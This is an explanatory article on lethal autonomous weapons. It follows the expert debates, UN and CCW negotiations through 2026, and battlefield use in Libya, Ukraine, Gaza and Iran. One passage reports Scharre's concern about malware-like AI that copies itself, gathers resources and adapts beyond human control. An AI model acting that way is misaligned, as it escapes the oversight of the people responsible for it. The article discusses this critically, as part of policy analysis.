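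Russell was more worried, because he expected autonomous weapons to leave people no time to correct a mistake. In the Cold War, Soviet warning systems reported American attacks that were not happening, and people stopped the response. But a country that could lose three-quarters of its installations before anyone woke its commanders would want defences that hit back automatically. Those defences would also respond to false alarms, and the other side's machines would then correctly detect an attack and answer it. Kallenborn described an experiment at the US Naval Postgraduate School that set two swarms of 50 drones against each other. Speed mattered most, including how quickly the drones processed information, so each side has a reason to cut out the pauses in which a person might notice an error. Scharre later discussed a similar danger, under the name "flash war", with 80,000 Hours, a careers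 organisation that runs a podcast.

Kallenborn was not persuaded by the common claim that drones make it easier to start a war, because he thought armed forces were already careful about deliberate escalation. Russell thought it depended on the politics. The United States had used drones for years in parts of Pakistan where it would never have sent troops, and the conflict had stayed small because Pakistan's government unofficially tolerated it. Russell dismissed the hope that drones might fight each other and spare people, arguing that a country that lost such a contest would have no more reason to surrender than if it had lost a baseball game.

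False alarms are most dangerous where nuclear weapons are involved. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2018), Ariel Conn spoke to Scharre and Michael Horowitz, a political scientist, about Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer whose computer reported five incoming American missiles in 1983. Petrov judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike would have been much larger. Both guests feared that someone in Petrov's position in the future might trust the software too much. Horowitz expected weaker nuclear states to be the most tempted to automate, because they fear losing their weapons in a first strike. He worried even more about AI in conventional forces, since a country that expects to lose a war faster may turn to nuclear weapons sooner. Scharre wanted an international norm against putting nuclear weapons on drones. Horowitz doubted that countries would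 observe it if such drones made them feel safer. *Automating Nuclear Threats in the Age of AI* (Schwartz, Horowitz and Panda, 2026) discussed how countries might also be tempted to automate the decision to launch because it could make their threats more credible.

### Scalability

Russell expected accidental harm to civilians to decline as the technology improved. His main concern was still the one behind *Slaughterbots*, that attackers who need no pilots can use as many drones as they can buy. He called this scalability, a term from computing. Google, for example, answers billions of searches by adding computers, without hiring billions of people. Someone who bought a couple of hundred thousand football-sized drones could try to wipe out a city or an ethnic group. Better target recognition would not protect the victims of such an attack, because they would be the intended targets.

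Russell had heard in the White House that the United States would never use the weapons in this way. He answered that mass-produced weapons do not stay with the armies that order them, an argument also made in the 2015 letter. He said that about 75 million Kalashnikovs are in private hands. He also recalled that Henry Kissinger had advised President Nixon to give up biological weapons because they were cheap, would spread quickly and would end up being used against American civilians.

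Kallenborn had argued in print that drone swarms could be weapons of mass destruction. He thought a million drones might do as much harm as the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, but far less than the largest hydrogen bombs. Russell replied that a swarm would not need to kill so many people. He said it could kill selected people in a city the size of New York and stay to control the rest, leaving the buildings and industry intact for the attacker. But small quadcopters usually fly for less than an hour on a battery, so the attacker would need a way to keep recharging them.

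The swarms that armies had shown in public were far smaller. Russell knew of demonstrations with up to about 250 drones, which mostly flew in formation. Kallenborn's best example was Perdix, a swarm of 103 small drones that American F/A-18 fighters released around 2016. He was struck that MIT students had designed it. He doubted that the 75 drones India had just shown at an army parade were a true swarm.

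A few drones can still threaten a valuable target. Kallenborn recalled a study by students at the Naval Postgraduate School that modelled an attack on an American destroyer by eight drones, four Israeli Harops and four ordinary commercial drones. About four typically got through. The study used a mathematical model rather than a trial at sea, and sinking or damaging a warship is far less destructive than destroying a city. The study helps Russell's case mainly by giving a major naval power a selfish reason to want limits on small drones.

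### One error shared by 10,000 drones

The drones in a swarm share information, so Kallenborn worried that they would also share mistakes. Suppose 10,000 drones each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of mistaking a civilian for a soldier during a mission. If their errors are independent, about ten drones will make this mistake per mission, and rarely more than 20. If the swarm instead makes a single judgement for all its drones, with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the average is still ten errors per mission. But 999 missions out of 1,000 will have no such errors, and in the other one all 10,000 drones will target the wrong people.

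This makes the testing problem worse. If an army ran 100 trials of the second swarm, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing go wrong. A swarm that accepted every drone's report without checking would be even worse, because at least one of 10,000 drones is almost certain to make a mistake. Engineers could require several drones to agree before any attacked, which would catch a faulty camera but not a flaw in the software that all the drones run. Kallenborn added that even if every drone reported correctly, the swarm could draw the wrong conclusion from the combined information.

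He also thought drones could make chemical weapons attractive again. Armies gave them up partly because the wind might blow the gas back at their own troops or onto civilians, and drones that release it on target would weaken that reason. This seems to conflict with his claim that swarms are hard to control, although a ruthless attacker might find a swarm accurate enough despite mistakes that a careful one wouldn't accept.

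Kallenborn did not think every group that wanted such weapons could get them. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with sarin in 1995, had about a billion dollars, but when one of its members fell into a vat that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin, he came out unharmed. Russell answered that no companies are in business to sell chemical and biological weapons, whereas some already sell autonomous ones.

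### Was anyone building them?

Scharre said in 2020 that if there was an arms race, it was "a very strange one because no one is building the weapons". He was using a political science definition of an arms race as spending beyond the normal pace of modernisation. Most military robots were still remote-controlled, and most of the money still went on traditional equipment. He also thought that armies had good reasons to keep people involved, because a weapon is no advantage if it does the wrong thing or an enemy takes it over.

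Kallenborn, however, saw a pressure toward autonomy. An enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its operator, but a drone that doesn't need the link can keep operating. This matters most for large numbers of cheap drones, whose owners can accept losing some. By February 2021, Russell thought governments had gone from considering autonomous weapons to fearing that their enemies would get them first, which he said is how arms races begin.

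Scharre and Russell also counted existing weapons differently. Scharre considered the Israeli Harpy an exception, in service since the 1990s but sold to only a handful of countries, including India and China. Russell considered it one of a growing range that included the smaller Mini Harpy, a Chinese helicopter with a machine gun called the Blowfish, and the Turkish Kargu. The Kargu's maker advertised that it could recognise faces and attack autonomously, though such advertising is better evidence of what armies want than of what the weapon can do.

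Scharre discussed only the Harpy, but Russell said that it was "also called the Harop". They are different weapons. The Harpy finds radars by itself, while the later Harop carries cameras that let an operator choose the target and call off the attack. Russell's example of what such weapons do was a bus that Azerbaijan had destroyed with "a version" of the Harpy in its conflict with Armenia over Nagorno-Karabakh. He acknowledged that people still disputed why the bus was hit, and that it was said to be carrying soldiers. If the weapon was a Harop, a person may well have chosen the bus, so the strike is poor evidence that a machine selected human targets.

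### The dispute over Slaughterbots

Scharre had already argued with Russell in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* about *Slaughterbots*, the film in which terrorists use swarms of tiny armed drones. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the think tank where he works, published the start of his first article as *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He considered the film excellent propaganda but wrote that it "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban.

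According to passages quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), Scharre thought the film made four doubtful assumptions: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that nobody would have an effective defence, that terrorists would get hold of military weapons, and that they would be able to launch huge coordinated attacks. He pointed out that the American government was already working on ways to jam, hack and shoot down small drones, and wrote that even chicken wire could defeat the ones in the film.

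Russell had told Crowder a few weeks earlier that he knew of no effective defence. The US Navy had a laser that could bring down one fairly large drone at a time, but it would be little use against a swarm. Manufacturers could probably protect drones against electromagnetic pulses. He also said a slaughterbot would need to work only half the time. Chicken wire over the windows might protect a building but would do little for a crowd in the street.

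Russell and his colleagues answered Scharre point by point. In his reply, which CNAS (2018) posted, Scharre wrote that people who agree about what is technically feasible can still disagree about sociology, politics and institutions. He noted that 13 homemade drones had just attacked a Russian air base in Syria. He expected larger and more autonomous attacks, and eventually swarms, but did not think non-state groups were likely to reach the scale of mass destruction. Kallenborn told Russell in 2021 that he had not found the arguments against the film all that convincing.

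Their positions are closer than the titles of their articles suggest. Like Scharre, Russell expected terrorists to build a few dozen weapons at most, and Scharre accepted that nobody could keep the basic technology from them. They disagreed about whether governments would order such drones by the million and then lose control of them, as they had with Kalashnikovs.

Later work supports parts of both cases. Choussat (2026) argues that most of the technology for a slaughterbot now exists, and that fist-sized drones and weapons able to track people are already at the front in Ukraine. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Moving Targets* lists jamming, physical barriers and interception among the defences against drones, which lends some support to Scharre's suggestion of chicken wire, but it also stresses that cheap drones get past traditional defences.

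### Four ways to control the weapons

Russell had worked for more than a decade on verification for the nuclear test ban treaty, and he was frank about the weaknesses of his proposals. One turned the partial ban he had suggested in 2017 into a size limit, under which states would ban only autonomous weapons with a payload under perhaps 5 or 20 kilograms. He cited a nineteenth-century agreement, signed in St Petersburg, that banned explosive projectiles under 400 grams. Size is easy to measure, so the limit comes close to the clear line that Scharre recommends, and it targets the weapons most likely to spread. But it would not cover the Harpy, whose payload Russell put at 50 pounds, or about 23 kilograms. It would also allow many of the larger weapons that could start a war by accident. And inspectors could not tell whether a small drone was autonomous by weighing it.

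Russell's second proposal, which he had also described to Crowder, was to control drone makers as governments control chemical companies. It would cover only hardware, since he saw little hope of controlling software. He thought terrorists could still attack with 20 or 30 drones, perhaps killing ten times as many people as a typical truck bomb, but not with 100,000. Perry objected that drone parts seemed easier to get than chemical weapons. Russell disagreed, noting that even the Syrian government had needed shell companies to obtain chemicals in bulk. But Syria did obtain them, and the Combating Terrorism Center describes consumer drones as potent weapons in Ukraine. Regulators would therefore have to monitor a large legal market in the weapon's main component.

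A third proposal dealt with drones that a software update could turn from remote-controlled into autonomous. Russell would allow onboard computers to navigate and process images, but they would have no physical connection to the circuit that fires the weapon. Only a signal from a remote operator could fire it. He acknowledged that an army could get around this by replacing the operator with another computer at the base. That would still be slower and easier to jam than a computer on the drone. But an army that expects jamming would have a strong reason to reject the rule.

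Russell therefore also wanted a fixed ratio of human control stations to weapons. If a country had hundreds of millions of weapons and five control stations, nobody could believe that people were approving each attack. The ratio would expose such an extreme case but would be less useful for ordinary stockpiles, because armies store far more disposable weapons than they use at once. A country with 100,000 drones might fly only 500 on any day and have enough operators for those. Counting the stations also doesn't show whether people or computers will operate them. Russell called these last two measures an absolute minimum.

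### Tracing an attack

Kallenborn was more optimistic about verification, at least for swarms. He argued that if thousands of drones attack together, people cannot be steering them all, so the drones must be highly autonomous. This is a good inference about how the drones fly, but a person could still have approved the list of targets. He also thought that evidence gathered after an attack could be enough to shame or punish those responsible, as when the United States responded to Syria's use of sarin. He conceded that this would probably not work between major powers already at war. Russell was warier of unverified treaties because the Soviet Union had expanded its biological weapons programme after signing the treaty against such weapons.

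FLI's 2018 pledge had warned that autonomous weapons would make killing harder to trace, and Russell told the journalists Harter and Whittell that swarms would be "unattributable". Kallenborn thought a large attack might be easier to trace, because defenders would bring down many drones that investigators could examine. But he admitted that an attacker could launch drones from a pickup truck and drive away before the drones reached their target. Russell replied that a mortar bomb made in Vietnam does not prove that the Vietnamese fired it. Investigators can identify a manufacturer from wreckage, but they would then need its sales records, which is another argument for Russell's controls on industry.

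### A precedent for governing AI

Perry began the 2020 episode by asking how the world could handle subtler problems with AI if it could not agree that AI should not decide to kill. Emilia Javorsky, who by then led FLI's work on autonomous weapons, said in her introduction to the 2021 episode that without such an agreement "we are completely toast". She believed that the early ban on biological weapons had helped people trust biotechnology, while nuclear weapons had held back nuclear power for decades.

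Russell hoped that an agreement on weapons would weaken the idea of AI as a race for global dominance. He compared very advanced AI to a digital newspaper, which one person can have without taking it from anyone else. The comparison works for the wealth that AI might create, but less well for military power, which depends on being stronger than a rival.

Scharre agreed that people who worry about long-term risks from AI should want countries to agree on some rules for autonomous weapons, even if the particular rules do not matter much. Governments, scientists and campaigners would get to know one another and develop "institutional muscle memory". He noted that the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots had grown out of relationships formed in campaigns against landmines and cluster munitions. By his reasoning, even a modest agreement would be useful, while Javorsky's argument requires a firm prohibition.

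Scharre did not think autonomous weapons themselves threatened human survival, unless somebody connected AI to the decision to launch nuclear weapons, which he called "basically nuts". When Perry asked about AI in the long term, he said it was a concern, though people in Washington rarely discussed it. He was "deeply concerned" about advanced malware that could copy itself, gather resources and adapt, even if it had no goal that a human would recognise. He thought people might underestimate such a system because they expect a dangerous intelligence to resemble their own. He was not worried that a machine would become conscious.

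## What happened to the treaty and the weapons, 2021–2026

Late in 2021 the Future of Life Institute released a second film, *Slaughterbots – if human: kill()*, ahead of a CCW review conference in Geneva. The treaty's members hold these conferences about every five years and can use them to begin work on new law. CHAI's *Future of Life Institute* (2021), a notice from Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, reports that Russell joined a panel discussion on the weapons after the film.

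The conference met that December but did not agree to negotiate a treaty. Reuters reported that Russia, India and the United States were among the governments that doubted the need for one. The members gave their Group of Governmental Experts ten more days of meetings in 2022 and told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures". In 2023 they asked the group to formulate elements of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be legally binding.

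### Votes at the General Assembly

Supporters of a treaty also took the subject to the UN General Assembly in New York, where no state has a veto. Austria proposed the first resolution in 2023, with 42 co-sponsors. The full Assembly has since voted on the subject every December.

| Date | For | Against | Abstained | States voting against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | Belarus, India, Mali, Russia |
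| 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Belarus, North Korea, Russia |
| 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia, United States |

More governments voted for these resolutions than support a treaty. Assembly resolutions do not bind governments, and none of these opened negotiations, so a government gave up little by voting for them. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), the 2024 resolution created a new UN forum for discussing the weapons. The 2025 resolution went a little further. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* summarises it as a call for the CCW's members to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations".

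The United States had opposed neither of the earlier resolutions but voted against this one. Israel, which had abstained in 2023, also voted no. India no longer voted against or abstained. China abstained in 2023 and 2025, although in 2018 it had called for a ban on using the weapons.

The Assembly's disarmament committee votes on each resolution first, and its totals can be quite different from those in the final vote. In 2025 the committee vote was 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), and the resolution had gained eight more supporters by the final vote. In the autumn of 2026 the committee approved another resolution with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

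### The review conference of November 2026

The expert group finished its work in September 2026. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that 128 countries had agreed on a text defining the weapons, in talks that the Netherlands oversaw. Magnus Løvold, who covers the talks for a newsletter and favours a treaty, thought the group's report was heavily watered down. His *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened next.

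The Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Its objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged delegates in a video message to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions".

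The main proposal was to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states wanted to finish within a year. Halfway through the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 supporters (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*), and Farge (2026) put the number at around 100 (*States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*). The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules. Human Rights Watch had counted more than 100 supporters of a treaty at the start of 2024, so the majority seems to have held steady rather than grown. The 2024 and 2026 counts may cover different groups of states, because the UN has 193 members and the CCW has 128.

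This position is also milder than the ban that 26 states supported in 2018, because it would prohibit some autonomous weapons and only restrict others. A state can support this position and still expect to keep some weapons that select their own targets.

The argument in Geneva was about a few words. The CCW's existing rules on particular weapons are protocols, which bind the states that accept them, whereas an "instrument" could be a treaty or merely a political declaration. By Thursday evening some delegations had proposed replacing "protocol" with "instrument" and "negotiate" with "consider and formulate". On Friday a new draft offered a "framework protocol", and according to Løvold nobody seemed to know what that was. The majority then agreed to an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning on Saturday, the draft still said that states would negotiate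 an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" and to the prohibitions, and by half past three the draft contained neither.

On 21 November the 128 parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons over the next two years. Because this requires consensus, any party can still block it. They did not agree to negotiate a treaty, and they left open whether the instrument will be legally binding.

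The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, called this a significant achievement. He told AFP that the next stage should be to work out which weapons international humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, 2026). The Swiss foreign ministry also welcomed the mandate, in a release that Ziegler reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Max Tegmark, speaking for FLI, called the mandate "an empty agreement" that would drag out discussions for years. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Farge that the outcome was disappointing but "could have been much worse".

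The mandate goes further than those of 2021 and 2023 because states are now supposed to produce an instrument, not just possible measures or a list of elements. But it uses the same verb as in 2021, "elaborate", and the states that object to binding rules still have a veto. The timetable is also slow. In November 2017 Russell put the odds of a ban within ten years at less than even, and two more years of talks will run past the end of that ten-year period.

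Some observers and former military officials told Farge that states should consider leaving the CCW process. Campaigners had already secured treaties against landmines and cluster munitions through talks outside the CCW, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither. A separate treaty on autonomous weapons could be stricter and arrive sooner, but it would probably begin without the countries most able to build them. Richard Moyes thought the nuclear ban was worth having even without the nuclear-armed states. Such a treaty would offer much less to someone who mainly fears an arms race between great powers.

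### The Kargu-2 in Libya

In March 2021, a month after Russell mentioned the Turkish Kargu on FLI's podcast, a UN panel of experts reported on violations of the arms embargo on Libya. The panel wrote that in 2020, as forces allied with the Libyan government pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar, drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down these troops and attacked them remotely. It said the autonomous systems could attack without a data link to their operator.

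The report does not establish that a robot killed anyone on its own, though newspapers soon reported that this might have happened for the first time. It does not say that a Kargu killed anyone, and its wording leaves open whether Kargus or piloted drones carried out a given attack. It also describes what the weapon's programming allowed but does not show that soldiers used it that way, and a Kargu can also fly under an operator's control.

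Zachary Kallenborn asked in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* whether a flying killer robot had been used in Libya, and answered "quite possibly". The head of STM, the Kargu's manufacturer, denied it, telling *Nikkei Asia* that the drone could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button. STM had an interest in denying it, but also had a commercial motive for its earlier advertising of autonomous attacks, so neither statement settles the question. Wreckage could show which drone hit a convoy, but investigators would need the drone's software logs or testimony from its operators to find out whether anyone had approved the target.

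### Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has produced much better evidence of how armies use autonomy, mostly in weapons for which people still choose the targets. Armies use it mainly because of jamming. An operator who steers a small drone by video may lose the signal in the last few hundred metres, when accuracy matters most. With terminal guidance, the operator marks a target on the screen and software on the drone follows it for the rest of the flight, even if the link fails.

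Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that autonomous navigation could raise the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An army would then need one or two drones for each hit instead of five to ten. This gives armies a strong incentive to automate and bears out Kallenborn's expectation that jamming would push them towards autonomy. But under Paul Scharre's definition these drones are only semi-autonomous, like homing torpedoes.

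A smaller number of Ukrainian drones may have attacked autonomously. In October 2023 *New Scientist* reported that the Ukrainian company Saker had acknowledged small-scale use of its Scout drone to find and attack targets without human oversight. The drones were meant to attack vehicles such as tanks, not infantry, but people may well have been inside any vehicles they hit. The evidence comes from the manufacturer and does not identify particular strikes or victims.

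Small drone swarms have also reached the front. *The Wall Street Journal*, in *AI-Powered Drone Swarms Have Now Entered the Battlefield* (2025), reported that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times, usually with three drones and sometimes with as many as eight. Soldiers chose the target area, and the drones coordinated with one another to determine when to strike. These swarms were far smaller than the hundreds of thousands of drones that Russell feared.

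None of these cases is a confirmed attack in which a machine chose people to kill and nobody approved the choice. The Libya case is disputed, Saker's account lacks independent confirmation, and in the other cases people chose the target or the target area. General statements about the battlefield often blur this distinction. Deen writes of autonomous weapons, "particularly drones", in Ukraine, Palestine, Lebanon, Iran and African civil wars, but identifies no strike that a machine decided on. In its statement after the conference, Stop Killer Robots said that armies were already deploying the technology, but it included "AI in the targeting cycle", which also covers software that only advises people.

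### Software that recommends targets

A system that recommends targets falls outside most definitions of an autonomous weapon because it does not attack anything. It may search images and intercepted messages, rank what it finds and propose a strike, but a person decides whether to attack, and a crew or another weapon carries out the attack. Because there is a human in the loop, a treaty limited to weapons that select and engage targets by themselves would not cover the software.

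Moyes was concerned about whether that person understands the attack. The best-known example comes from Gaza, where a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* in April 2024, based on interviews with six intelligence officers. Some officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorists. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts had to examine each target independently.

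If the officers' account is accurate, a human approved each strike but exercised hardly any judgement, so the strikes would fail Article 36's test of meaningful human control. An autonomous missile confined to a square kilometre that its commander has just checked might pass it more easily.

The American programme Maven raises the same problem on a larger scale. The data company Palantir became a main supplier after Google left. By 2026 Maven was helping to choose targets in the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February. This was a step in the direction Peter Asaro had warned of in 2018. *Newsweek*'s *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reported that the system helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours.

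That is a strike about every 86 seconds, but each one could have been considered for longer, because many people can review targets at once and planners may have prepared some of them long before. Half an hour of one analyst's time for each of 1,000 targets comes to 500 hours, or about 63 eight-hour shifts, which a large military could manage. The pace makes careless approval more likely but does not prove that it happened.

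One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. *Newsweek* said press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir said there was no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outlook India*'s *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision but did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike, *The Next Web* (2026) reported.

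Without the Pentagon's findings, outsiders cannot say how much the software contributed. Old intelligence would have misled an analyst using paper maps too. Software could have made the problem worse by presenting outdated information as a finished recommendation, or by leaving people less time to question it. Either way, Minab shows that a human's approval may do little to protect civilians when the information behind it is wrong. It is not a known case of a machine attacking on its own.

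### What became of the pledge

FLI's 2018 pledge created no body to check whether signatories kept it. It covers only weapons with no human in the loop, so signatories can supply software for systems like Maven without breaking it.

Google DeepMind is the best-known company to have signed. Google's AI principles, published after the Maven protests, ruled out work on weapons, but Google removed that commitment in February 2025. DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, co-wrote the post explaining the new principles. The post argued that companies and democratic governments should work together on AI that supports national security. *Time* had reported in August 2024 that about 200 DeepMind employees had signed a letter asking the company to end its contracts with military organisations.

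The revision removed a broader promise that Google had made separately, so it does not show that Google DeepMind has broken the pledge. A company can drop its objection to weapons in general and still refuse to build autonomous ones. But the pledge is now a much more important limit than it was in 2018, when Google's own principles went further.

Elon Musk also signed the pledge. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that his company SpaceX and its AI subsidiary xAI were competing in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms that respond to spoken commands. Such work would break the pledge if the swarm found its own victims within an area someone had named, but not if a person approved each lethal attack. An outsider could not easily tell which kind of system a company was building.

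### The podcast after 2021

FLI's podcast returned to the subject on 14 December 2023, eight days before the General Assembly's first vote, with *Frank Sauer on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2023). Sauer is a German political scientist who studies military technology. The episode revisited several of the earlier disputes, with about 11 minutes on low-tech defences against drones, where Scharre had brought up chicken wire, and about 14 minutes on whether people will trust autonomous systems too much. It ended with the legal terms and the political chances of regulation.

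The size of the earlier episodes' audience is unknown, and so is whether the episodes changed any government's position. FLI advertises a newsletter with more than 70,000 subscribers, but the newsletter covers all of FLI's work, so the figure is a poor guide to the podcast's audience. Any influence would be hard to trace because Moyes, Mary Wareham and Bonnie Docherty were already putting their arguments to diplomats in Geneva when Ariel Conn interviewed them. A delegate who repeated one of those arguments could easily have heard it in person.
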